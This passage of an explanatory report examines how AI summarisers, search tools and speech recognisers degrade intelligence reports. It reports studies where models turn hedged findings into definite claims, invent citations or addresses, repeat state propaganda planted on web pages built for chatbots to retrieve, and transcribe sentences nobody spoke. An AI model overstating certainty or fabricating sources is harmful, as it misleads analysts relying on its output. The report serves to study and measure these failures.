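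Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts, and they suggest using Claude for summarisation. That seems generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose count of 40 was double that of the abstracts, a difference that only narrowly missed statistical significance. Changes of tense also matter a great deal to an analyst, though a medical reader might consider a shift from "was associated with" to "is associated with" harmless. If a report that ships "were at their berths" at ten o'clock on Tuesday is summarised as "the ships are at their berths", it becomes a claim about the present.

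Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, or to rewrite them as news or in plain language. Another model then compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. Averaged over the tasks, the five models changed the certainty of 30 to 49 per cent of the sentences. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Four of the five made tentative scientific findings firmer in at least half of cases.

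The exact rates deserve some caution, because the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed with one another only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The judging model did, however, come closer to their average view than a typical person did. The direction of the bias seems more certain than its size, since it also appeared when the researchers tested models on 500 whole abstracts, with summarising among the tasks. In that test the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not yet checked this second measurement against human judges.

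Clinical notes are closer to intelligence reports, since doctors record what they suspect about one patient and how strongly. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, assembled 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 findings with their degree of certainty, from "no evidence of" through "likely" and "possible" to conditions still to be ruled out. Three models then summarised the documents for a clinician taking over the patient. The summaries omitted about half of the findings. Of the findings that remained, 38 to 42 per cent had become definite statements, and fewer than half kept their original degree of certainty. Multiplying the two rates gives about 23 or 24 of every 100 findings that appeared in the summaries with their certainty unchanged.

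Some of those omissions were surely sensible, because a handover note should be short. The team also found and matched the findings automatically, and people who checked a sample found the markings 82 per cent accurate. Even so, the errors were mostly in one direction, with only about 2 per cent of the findings that were kept becoming more tentative than the doctor had written them.

Summaries of speech may drop even more. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising removed many conversational expressions of doubt and made formal ones slightly more common. The sender of the convoy message was talking into a phone, so any doubt was probably expressed conversationally.

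Researchers disagree on why models do this. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work in which models put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already favour, and found no meaningful correlation. They also suggest that models have absorbed the habits of each type of writing, since science journalism tends to drop hedges and radiology reports keep them. If that is right, an analyst who asks for a "news-style brief" will lose more hedges than one who asks for a report. Consistent with this, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48 per cent of scientific findings when paraphrasing them and 75 per cent when writing them up as news.

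None of these experiments gave a model several reports that contradict one another, which is the normal situation for an analyst. In the nearest test, Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank clinical statements by certainty. It ordered 86 per cent of pairs correctly but only 48 per cent of sets of five, although it still labelled about 80 per cent of the individual statements correctly. Guessing would almost never produce the right order for five, so 48 per cent is a respectable result, but the drop suggests that comparing sources gets harder as their number grows, even when the model reads each one correctly.

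### What a faithfulness score leaves out

The best-known public scores come from the software company Vectara, which maintains a "hallucination leaderboard". According to DEV.co, the current version uses more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. Models summarise them, and a detection program checks whether the article supports each summary. In the May 2026 scores that CodingFleet reproduces, seven of the models, from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and zAI, had unsupported content in 9.8 to 12.0 per cent of their summaries. Vectara made this set of articles harder than the previous one, so these rates cannot be compared with older ones. The May list has no score for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

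Three of the models on the list also took part in the certainty tests, and their ranking reverses.

| Model | Unsupported content (Vectara, from CodingFleet) | Certainty changed in news rewriting (Belem and colleagues) | Certainty changed in medical paraphrase (Belem and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 66.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 55.7% | 27.4% |

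Three models from one company are too few to establish a rule, and the gaps in the first column are small. But an agency that used the leaderboard to choose among them would pick the one that most often changed the certainty of a scientific finding. The leaderboard also does not penalise omissions. DEV.co lists its measures as hallucination rate, factual consistency, answer rate and summary length, so a summary that correctly reports the shopkeeper's rumour and leaves out the pilot could get a perfect score.

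Programs that detect errors in summaries also make mistakes. *FaithBench* (2025) collected summaries on which leading detectors disagreed and had human experts label them. Most detectors were right about half the time. That figure does not apply to ordinary summaries, because the cases were chosen to be hard, but a summary that drops a "may" is probably closer to those cases than one that invents a ship.

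Newer checklists come closer to what an analyst needs. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions on certainty, including whether the summary keeps the difference between "likely" and "possible" and whether it credits a claim to the particular people who made it. A summary that credits a claim only to "local sources" would fail the attribution question. An analyst could use the same questions to check a sample of summaries by hand.

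### What helps and what does harm

Telling models to preserve uncertainty helps, but only partly. Du and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that told the models to rely only on the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of findings that kept their original certainty rose from 23 or 24 per cent to between 33 and 42 per cent. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, and the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64 to 42 per cent. Only the instruction that mentioned certainty removed the tilt towards firmer claims, so that the models overstated and understated certainty about equally often. That change helps someone skimming hundreds of summaries for a trend much more than it helps a commander acting on one sentence.

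A general instruction to be accurate can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. The number of broad conclusions in 100 abstracts rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tentatively compare this to people thinking of something more when they try not to. These models are now old, and similarly general instructions did no such harm in the 2026 tests. Telling the model what to keep (the hedge, the speaker, the date) still seems wiser than asking for accuracy.

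The two studies disagree on temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found the odds of a broad conclusion 76 per cent lower at zero than at 0.7, and recommend zero for important work. Belem and colleagues found that zero increased distortion in every model they tested, mostly by making claims more certain. The studies measured different things on different models, so both results may be correct. Belem and colleagues' result fits the invented convoy sentence, in which a program at zero always writes "left" and never "may". The clinical models also ran at zero and still turned two in five surviving findings into definite statements. An agency would have to test its own model on its own reports.

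The experiments above did not test quotations or links to the source, so the case for them is based on reasoning. If the model must support each sentence with a verbatim quotation, a simple program can check that the quoted words occur in the source, which catches many additions. The quotation should be a whole sentence, because a shorter one can omit a qualifier, as when "left" is quoted from "may have left". A link from each sentence to its source passage makes strengthened claims easier to spot if the analyst opens it, but neither method reveals a report that the model ignored.

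Shorter inputs should reduce omissions, since the model has less to leave out. Summarising one report at a time also lets the software copy the source, date and grade from the original record and print them beside the summary, so the model cannot drop them. This would have preserved the A4 grade in the pilot. A separate check might also recover some lost hedges. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified 78 per cent of uncertain statements when given them one at a time, yet preserved the certainty of fewer than half of the findings it kept in its summaries, so it could evidently recognise many of the hedges it removed.

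### Osiris and what has followed

US intelligence agencies have used summaries like these on open sources since at least 2024. ExecutiveGov relayed the CIA's plan for a tool that would show analysts the original source and answer their questions with sources attached. The tool, Osiris, had thousands of users across the 18 US intelligence agencies by May 2024, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). It writes annotated summaries of unclassified material that is publicly or commercially available, and has a chatbot for follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". He told Fortune (2024) that Osiris was the only large-scale use of a language model that the agency had made public.

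Annotations help less if they lead to text that AI has produced. The Aspen Institute (2024) describes the material that Osiris summarises as already processed by AI, and says the CIA uses AI for sorting, transcription and translation. For a foreign broadcast, an annotation might therefore take the analyst to an English transcript that already omits the "may".

The agencies still had a system for analysing open sources in late 2026, when hackers broke into it. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the breach on 24 November but did not name the system, so it may not have been Osiris. The CIA has meanwhile gone beyond summaries. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that AI "coworkers" would help analysts with basic tasks without doing their thinking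 for them (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to put these coworkers into all its analytic platforms within two years. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued in the summer that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026). If nobody compares such a report with its sources before it goes out, a missing hedge is unlikely to be noticed, because readers have only the report.

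## Retrieval: from fetched page to cited claim

Translation and summarisation programs work on texts that somebody has already collected. A retrieval-augmented system, such as an AI search tool, also chooses the texts before it writes an answer with links. The links are an advantage over a summary without sources because anyone can open them, but they also make an answer look checked even when nobody has checked it.

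### From question to answer

Suppose the analyst wants to check the convoy message and asks an AI search tool, "When did the convoy leave the port?"

A language model first turns the question into one or more search queries. This question assumes that the convoy has left, so the queries will probably look for a departure and may miss pages that put the ships at their berths. The wording of a question can also affect which sources are cited. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test of four chatbots by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, in which 18 per cent of answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state. For neutrally worded questions the figure was 11 per cent, according to The Insider. The analyst often cannot see the queries. Google acknowledged in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots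 would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can run several related searches in the background.

The search engine then finds candidate pages, and a ranker puts them in order. A common method represents the query and each passage as long lists of numbers, q and p, and scores how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

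The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for how large the numbers are. A score near 1 means the two texts are about the same thing, whether or not the passage is true. "The convoy left on Monday" and "the convoy did not leave on Monday" would get similar scores. Search companies combine such scores with other signals and rarely publish how they do it. The analyst sees the pages the tool cites, but not those the ranker placed too low or the search engine could not reach, such as a harbour pilot's message in a private group.

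Many systems cut each page into passages, often of a few hundred words, and give the model only the best-scoring ones, which can separate a claim from its caveat. One passage might end with "A local channel carried this unconfirmed message" and the next begin with "The convoy left the port before midnight". If the model receives only the second passage, it has no basis for hedging the claim. An analyst who opens the page sees both and may not realise that the model received only one.

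The model writes its answer from these passages much as it writes a summary, so it can drop a qualifier such as "may" here too. It can also add things it learned in training, and readers can't tell which parts came from the passages.

The last stage is citation. In some systems the model inserts citations as it writes, choosing from a numbered list of passages. In others a separate program links each sentence of the finished text to the passage most similar to it. A link added afterwards shows only that the passage resembles the sentence, not that the model relied on it. A model can also write a web address from memory, and that address may look plausible but not exist.

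Sometimes a search leaves no citation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The researchers had to read the text of the answers to work out which sources the model was using.

"Deep research" tools run this cycle many times before they write a long report. What the tool reads in one round shapes its next queries, so a false page found early can steer later searches. The report may cite dozens of pages, more than most analysts will open.

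### Four faults of citation

A citation can fail in four ways, which need different checks.

| Fault | What the analyst finds on opening the link | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The page does not exist | An error message | Opening the link |
| The page exists but does not contain the claim | A real article, often on the same subject | Reading the article |
| The page contains the claim, but the model got the claim elsewhere | Apparent support | Running the question again without that page, and even this may not settle it |
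| The page contains the claim but is a copy or a planted page | Apparent support | Tracing the claim to where it first appeared |

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for missing and wrong pages, as described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37 per cent wrong and Grok 3 got 94 per cent wrong.

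Grok 3's 200 answers included 154 citations that led to error pages, and it often made up the address even when it had identified the right article. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Perplexity Pro linked to reprints for three of its ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, although the newspaper has a partnership with Perplexity. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler (the program that collects pages). Reprints are a bigger problem for an analyst than for someone who just wants the story, because the analyst may grade the wrong publisher or miss a correction that appeared only in the original.

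The researchers ran each query once, and few people use these tools to identify excerpts. The tools are nearly two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. But the test shows that a tool can fail at a task a plain search handles easily.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the more usual case of people asking about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per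 cent had major accuracy problems.

The 31 per cent figure combines four assistants with very different results. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, and each of the others in less than 25 per cent. If all four answered equally many questions, the other three averaged about 17 per cent. An agency that used the combined figure to ban or approve "AI assistants" as a class would be ignoring a roughly fourfold difference between Gemini and the average of the others.

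Results improved somewhat from the BBC's earlier test, in which 51 per cent of answers had significant problems. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives the later figure as 37 per cent, which must cover a narrower set of answers than the 45 per cent. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in an appeal for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

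NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis counted individual claims instead of whole answers and found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of these claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabrications.

These tests compare an answer with the page it cites, so they cannot detect when the model took a claim from somewhere else and the page also contains it. Suppose a model learned in training that convoys leave this port every October. It writes that the convoy left on Monday, and the software finds a page containing the same claim. The analyst would believe that the answer came from the page. One way to check is to remove the page and see whether the answer changes.

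GDI did something close to this with Claude. It blocked 191 sites that it had attributed to hostile states' operations, then compared 34 pairs of answers with and without the block. The sites turned up in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the block and for one with it. The answers agreed with the contested claims about as often in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference). The claims could evidently reach the answers without the listed sites. The model may have found them on other sites, learned them in training or picked them up from the wording of the question, but the test cannot show which.

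This fault does little damage if the analyst grades the page and discards the answer, because the page supports the claim to the same degree either way. It does more damage when the answer contains a detail the page lacks, such as an hour of departure, and the analyst assumes the detail also came from the page.

### Planted pages and topics with few good ones

Some pages exist mainly so that AI tools will find them. Miller's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 companies that sell advertisers "generative engine optimisation", which means writing pages that AI tools are likely to retrieve and cite. Miller points out that planting pages on the live web works at once and requires no access to the model or its training data. Besides Russia, the states involved include Israel, which has spent money on seeding the internet with favourable articles for chatbots to pick up, according to Novak's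 *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (2026). Amateurs can do it too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that online groups got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that researches disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder found that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which makes it plausible that the articles are meant for machines. The articles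 also reach AI tools indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to posts. A chatbot could therefore cite Wikipedia for a claim that rests on a Pravda page.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time, and took this as evidence that the Kremlin could reach Western users through AI.

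Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They complained that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as false. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, four of them to support the claim.

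The researchers attributed the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations came from answers to ten narrow questions, five from NewsGuard and five written to match very specific Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no citations in 96 answers. If the network had corrupted the models, they argued, its sites should have appeared in answers to every kind of question.

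That is a reasonable test for corrupted training data, but it is weaker evidence against planting pages for search tools to find. Planted pages would work best on topics that nobody else has covered, so both explanations predict citations in the same places. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a data void deliberately, and Lawfare describes the accidental and deliberate routes as operating side by side. The dispute about intent matters less for grading a particular page, because if the only pages on a subject are a government's own claims and reprints of them, an analyst should discount them whether or not anyone meant a chatbot to find them.

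Later audits have not settled how often chatbots repeat such claims, partly because they count different things. NewsGuard reported in September 2025 that chatbots were spreading false information at twice the rate of a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) linked the rise to web access and fewer refusals to answer, which also made chatbots more useful. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, counted answers containing state-aligned propaganda, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The British think tank Demos, in the study that Miller co-wrote, tested claims from a single outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU has sanctioned. NPR and NewsGuard used recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. GDI deliberately chose data voids. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots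 Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) used software to generate 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

| Audit | What it asked about | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False Pravda stories | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Kremlin claims, broad and narrow | Supporting the claim | 5% |
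| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | The war in Ukraine | Citing a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies, from AllSides, 2026 | Global conflicts | State-aligned propaganda appearing | 57% |
| Demos, from Miller, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Recent false stories from three states | Failing to debunk clearly (chatbots only) | About 25% |
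| GDI, 2026 | Contested or false claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

An audit's result can depend heavily on what it counts. GDI's 70 per cent includes answers that attributed a claim to Moscow and warned that it was unconfirmed, as a careful analyst would want. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent and Claude in 28 per cent, or roughly a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that another 31 per cent of the answers, not included in the Demos figure, used the outlet's stories without saying where they came from. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions and had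 no evidence that Russia built the sites to mislead AI.

Greene and Shapiro have the best estimate for an ordinary user asking ordinary questions, because their sample is by far the largest and the rate fell further when the questions did not come from propaganda. NPR's comparison with ordinary search is also reassuring about chatbots, which left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, though the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

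Analysts often ask about events that major news outlets do not cover, such as whether a particular village has fallen or whether six ships have left a minor port. GDI's test comes closest to this kind of question. A working paper described by NPR found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources abounded and reliable ones were sparse. The language of the question can also affect the answer. According to NPR, researchers found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, and saw the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. An analyst who asks in the local language to find local sources may therefore also be selecting sources that a government controls.

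### Why the answer is not a source

An AI search tool has no first-hand knowledge of the events it describes, so the analyst should grade the page it relies on and, where possible, the person whose account the page carries. As with translation programs, a single reliability letter for the tool would average over very different cases, since the same tool may rely on a careful news agency for one question and a Pravda page for the next. Several answers that rely on the same page provide no more corroboration than the page alone. If no page supports a claim, the answer can suggest where to look but gives the analyst nothing to grade. Alyukov and colleagues point out that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, so a link to a reputable source does not guarantee that the source supports the claim.

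GDI's example of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye shows the difference. Russian state-aligned sites reported that Russia had taken the village, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. An analyst can grade that answer because Claude identified a source with an obvious interest and noted that it found no other confirmation. Mistral also named the ministry, but answered "Yes" and gave no caveat.

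GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, and how confidently the answers presented the claim was largely a matter of chance. Some did not mention it, some repeated it with a warning, some attributed it without comment and some stated it as fact. The situation on the ground was presumably the same throughout. An analyst who asked once and saw the claim stated as fact could not have told from the answer's tone that the others were possible.

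Tone was just as poor a guide to accuracy in the Tow Center's test. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts and signalled doubt in only 15 answers, so at least 119 of its wrong answers carried no warning. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more excerpts right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often. Hedges can also come too late to help. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

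Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. Asking again should help when the model has misread good pages. But at Volnoye, where all the reports Claude found led back to one ministry, a second search would probably have returned the same reports.

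## How errors build up over several layers

A page that a search tool cites may be a machine translation of a machine transcript, which puts the analyst several programs away from the person who spoke. The convoy message passed through three programs, for transcription, translation and summarisation. If each program is right 95 times in 100 and their errors are independent, all three are right about 86 times in 100, so the final sentence deserves a good deal less trust than the sender.

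### Speech that nobody spoke

Transcription comes first, so its mistakes reach every later program. Speech recognition programs get words wrong, and some also write sentences that nobody said. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, builds a transcript one token at a time and can go on writing plausible text while the speaker is silent.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group. Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in 1.4 per cent of the recordings, and did so more often for speakers who paused for longer. Of these inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up names. One speaker was "not sure exactly" what a boy was about to take, and Whisper's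 transcript added that he "killed a number of people". The researchers searched for inventions by comparing two runs, so they would have missed any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

Newer tests often use recordings that contain no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 86.9 per cent of such clips, and for 27.3 per cent after they adjusted its internal activity. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3 per cent for the same model, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the clips and settings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, found that four other companies' recognisers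 produced text for 25 to 36 per cent of noise-only files, while the system built for the study did so for 4.5 per cent.

Real speech is a fairer test. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people checked seven speech recognisers' transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and found invented text in 21 to 44 per cent of them, depending on the system. The clips were chosen because the systems disagreed most on them, so the rate on ordinary recordings must be far lower. Ten stock phrases per system, such as "thank you" and "okay", accounted for 55 per cent of the inventions on average, and a stray "thank you" would do the convoy report no harm. But a language model rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severe for at least six of the seven systems. The best detector caught 58.5 per cent of the affected clips, and almost half of its alarms were false.

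A speech recogniser's published accuracy may not reveal that it invents text. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and found that a low word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, can conceal dangerous inventions. The models invented more when the audio was noisy or unlike their training material.

A misheard word can do as much damage as invented text once another program uses the transcript. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, a recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with one that sounded similar. A language model that had correctly answered "fungus" from the accurate text answered "heat" from the transcript. Across the test, machine transcripts worsened the answers to 11.9 per cent of questions and improved the answers to 4.8 per cent.

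### The likelihood ratio

To work out how much a program weakens a report, an analyst needs to know how strong the report was originally. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is not evidence for or against the claim.

The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* explains the idea with two boxes of poker chips, one 60 per cent red and the other 40 per cent red. A gambler draws chips from one box without knowing which it is. The probability of drawing a red chip is 0.6 from the mostly red box and 0.4 from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red box by 3/2, and each blue chip multiplies them by 2/3. If the gambler starts at even odds, drawing 12 red and 8 blue chips justifies odds of better than 5 to 1 on the mostly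 red box.

When the convoy has left, the sender near the port reports its departure 80 per cent of the time (h = 0.8). When it has not, the sender reports a departure 5 per cent of the time (f = 0.05). These figures are invented, and a message that says only "may have left" does not count as a report. The ratio h/f is 16. If the analyst put the chance that the convoy had left at 20 per cent before the report, the odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 16 gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

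### One layer, then three

Suppose one program sits between the sender and the analyst. Let a be the probability that the output states the departure when the input does, and b the probability that the output states the departure when the input does not. If the program changes "may have left" to "left", that error counts towards b.

If the convoy has left, the analyst can read that it left for either of two reasons. The sender may have said so and the program kept it, with probability ah. Or the sender did not say so and the program put it in, with probability b(1 − h). Adding them gives ah + b(1 − h). If the convoy is still in port, the same steps give af + b(1 − f). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio for the machine's sentence:

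ratio after one layer = [ah + b(1 − h)] / [af + b(1 − f)]

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both weighted averages of a and b. If the program is more likely to state a departure that is in its input than one that is not, the numerator cannot be larger than a and the denominator cannot be smaller than b. The ratio therefore cannot exceed a/b. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, it is at most 19, even if the sender never makes a mistake.

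For a second layer, the analyst puts the results for the first in place of h and f and repeats the calculation.

| Layers | Output says "left" when the convoy has left | Output says "left" when it has not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 5.0% | 16 | 80% |
| 1 | 77.0% | 9.5% | 8.1 | 67% |
| 2 | 74.3% | 13.6% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 17.2% | 4.2 | 51% |

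After passing through three programs that are each right 95 per cent of the time, a good source's report of a departure leaves the analyst with roughly even odds that it happened. Even if the source were infallible, the probability would be only 61 per cent. The layers also make silence less informative. Hearing nothing directly from the good source lowers the probability of a departure from 20 to 5 per cent, but a text that has passed through three layers and doesn't mention one lowers it only to 8 per cent.

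Nearly all of the fall in the ratio comes from b. If the program drops more true reports, so that a falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the ratio after one layer falls only from 8.1 to 7.4. If b rises from 0.05 to 0.20 instead, the ratio falls to 3.4.

### Why the claim itself matters

The value of b varies from claim to claim. A program is unlikely to state falsely that the convoy left port behind a red tugboat with two ships under tow, because it would have to invent those exact details. It is much more likely to state falsely that the convoy left. "Left" is one of the likeliest verbs in a text about a convoy and a port, and if the source says the convoy may have left, the program can drop the hedge.

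The clinical summaries of Du and colleagues give a rough idea of b for a hedged claim. They presented about 20 per cent of tentative findings as definite, counting the findings they omitted. The table keeps a at 0.95 and uses the same sender as before. The two smallest values of b are made up.

| b | Kind of claim | Ceiling (a/b) | Ratio after one layer | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
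| 0.001 | Odd and detailed | 950 | 15.7 | 80% |
| 0.01 | Unusual | 95 | 13.4 | 77% |
| 0.05 | As in the example above | 19 | 8.1 | 67% |
| 0.20 | Expected, and hedged in the input | 4.75 | 3.4 | 46% |

An analyst can therefore put more weight on a surprising detail in machine output than on an expected one. A program would write the expected detail with little help from the source, even though that detail feels safer to rely on.

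The advice has a limit, because even a small b produces more false claims than true ones when the event is rarer than the error. Suppose that one post in 10,000 announces an attack and that a translator turns an innocent post into an announcement once in 1,000 (b = 0.001). Among 10,000 posts the analyst would see about one real announcement and ten false ones, so each alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. The police at Beitar Illit acted on "attack them", an odd claim with a small b that was still false.

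### Cascaded inference

Lawyers faced the same problem with witnesses. Schum and Martin's *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982) uses likelihood ratios to analyse cascaded inference, in which one or more stages of reasoning lie between the evidence and the question. If a witness says the defendant was at the scene, a juror has to judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there points to guilt. Each stage has its own rates of correct and false reports, and the expressions that combine them have the same form as the layer formula. Hearsay adds a further stage, because the person repeating a statement may attribute to the speaker something they didn't say, much as a summariser may present a guess as a fact.

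When the errors at each stage depend only on the stage before, a chain of reasoning cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is. For the convoy, the final ratio therefore cannot exceed the lowest a/b of the three programs. An agency whose translator has a ceiling of 5 for some dialect gains very little by buying a better summariser.

Schum and Martin also found that the likelihood ratio of an event does not alone determine the value of testimony about it, because the ratio does not show how rare the event is. The layer formula behaves the same way. A cautious sender might report only 16 per cent of departures and report a departure falsely 1 per cent of the time. That ratio is 16, the same as the first sender's, but after one layer it is 3.3 instead of 8.1. The cautious sender says "left" so seldom that most false sentences saying so come from the program. Both senders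 might deserve a B, so an Admiralty letter cannot show that the cautious sender's reports lose more of their value in the program.

### Can processing add anything?

The fall in the ratio is an example of the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory. If a program's output depends on the convoy only through the text it receives, the output cannot contain more information about the convoy than that text did. In the layer formula, a program replaces h with b + (a − b)h and f with b + (a − b)f. Multiplying both by a − b doesn't change their ratio, but adding b to both moves it towards 1. A later program cannot undo this if it receives only the earlier program's output.

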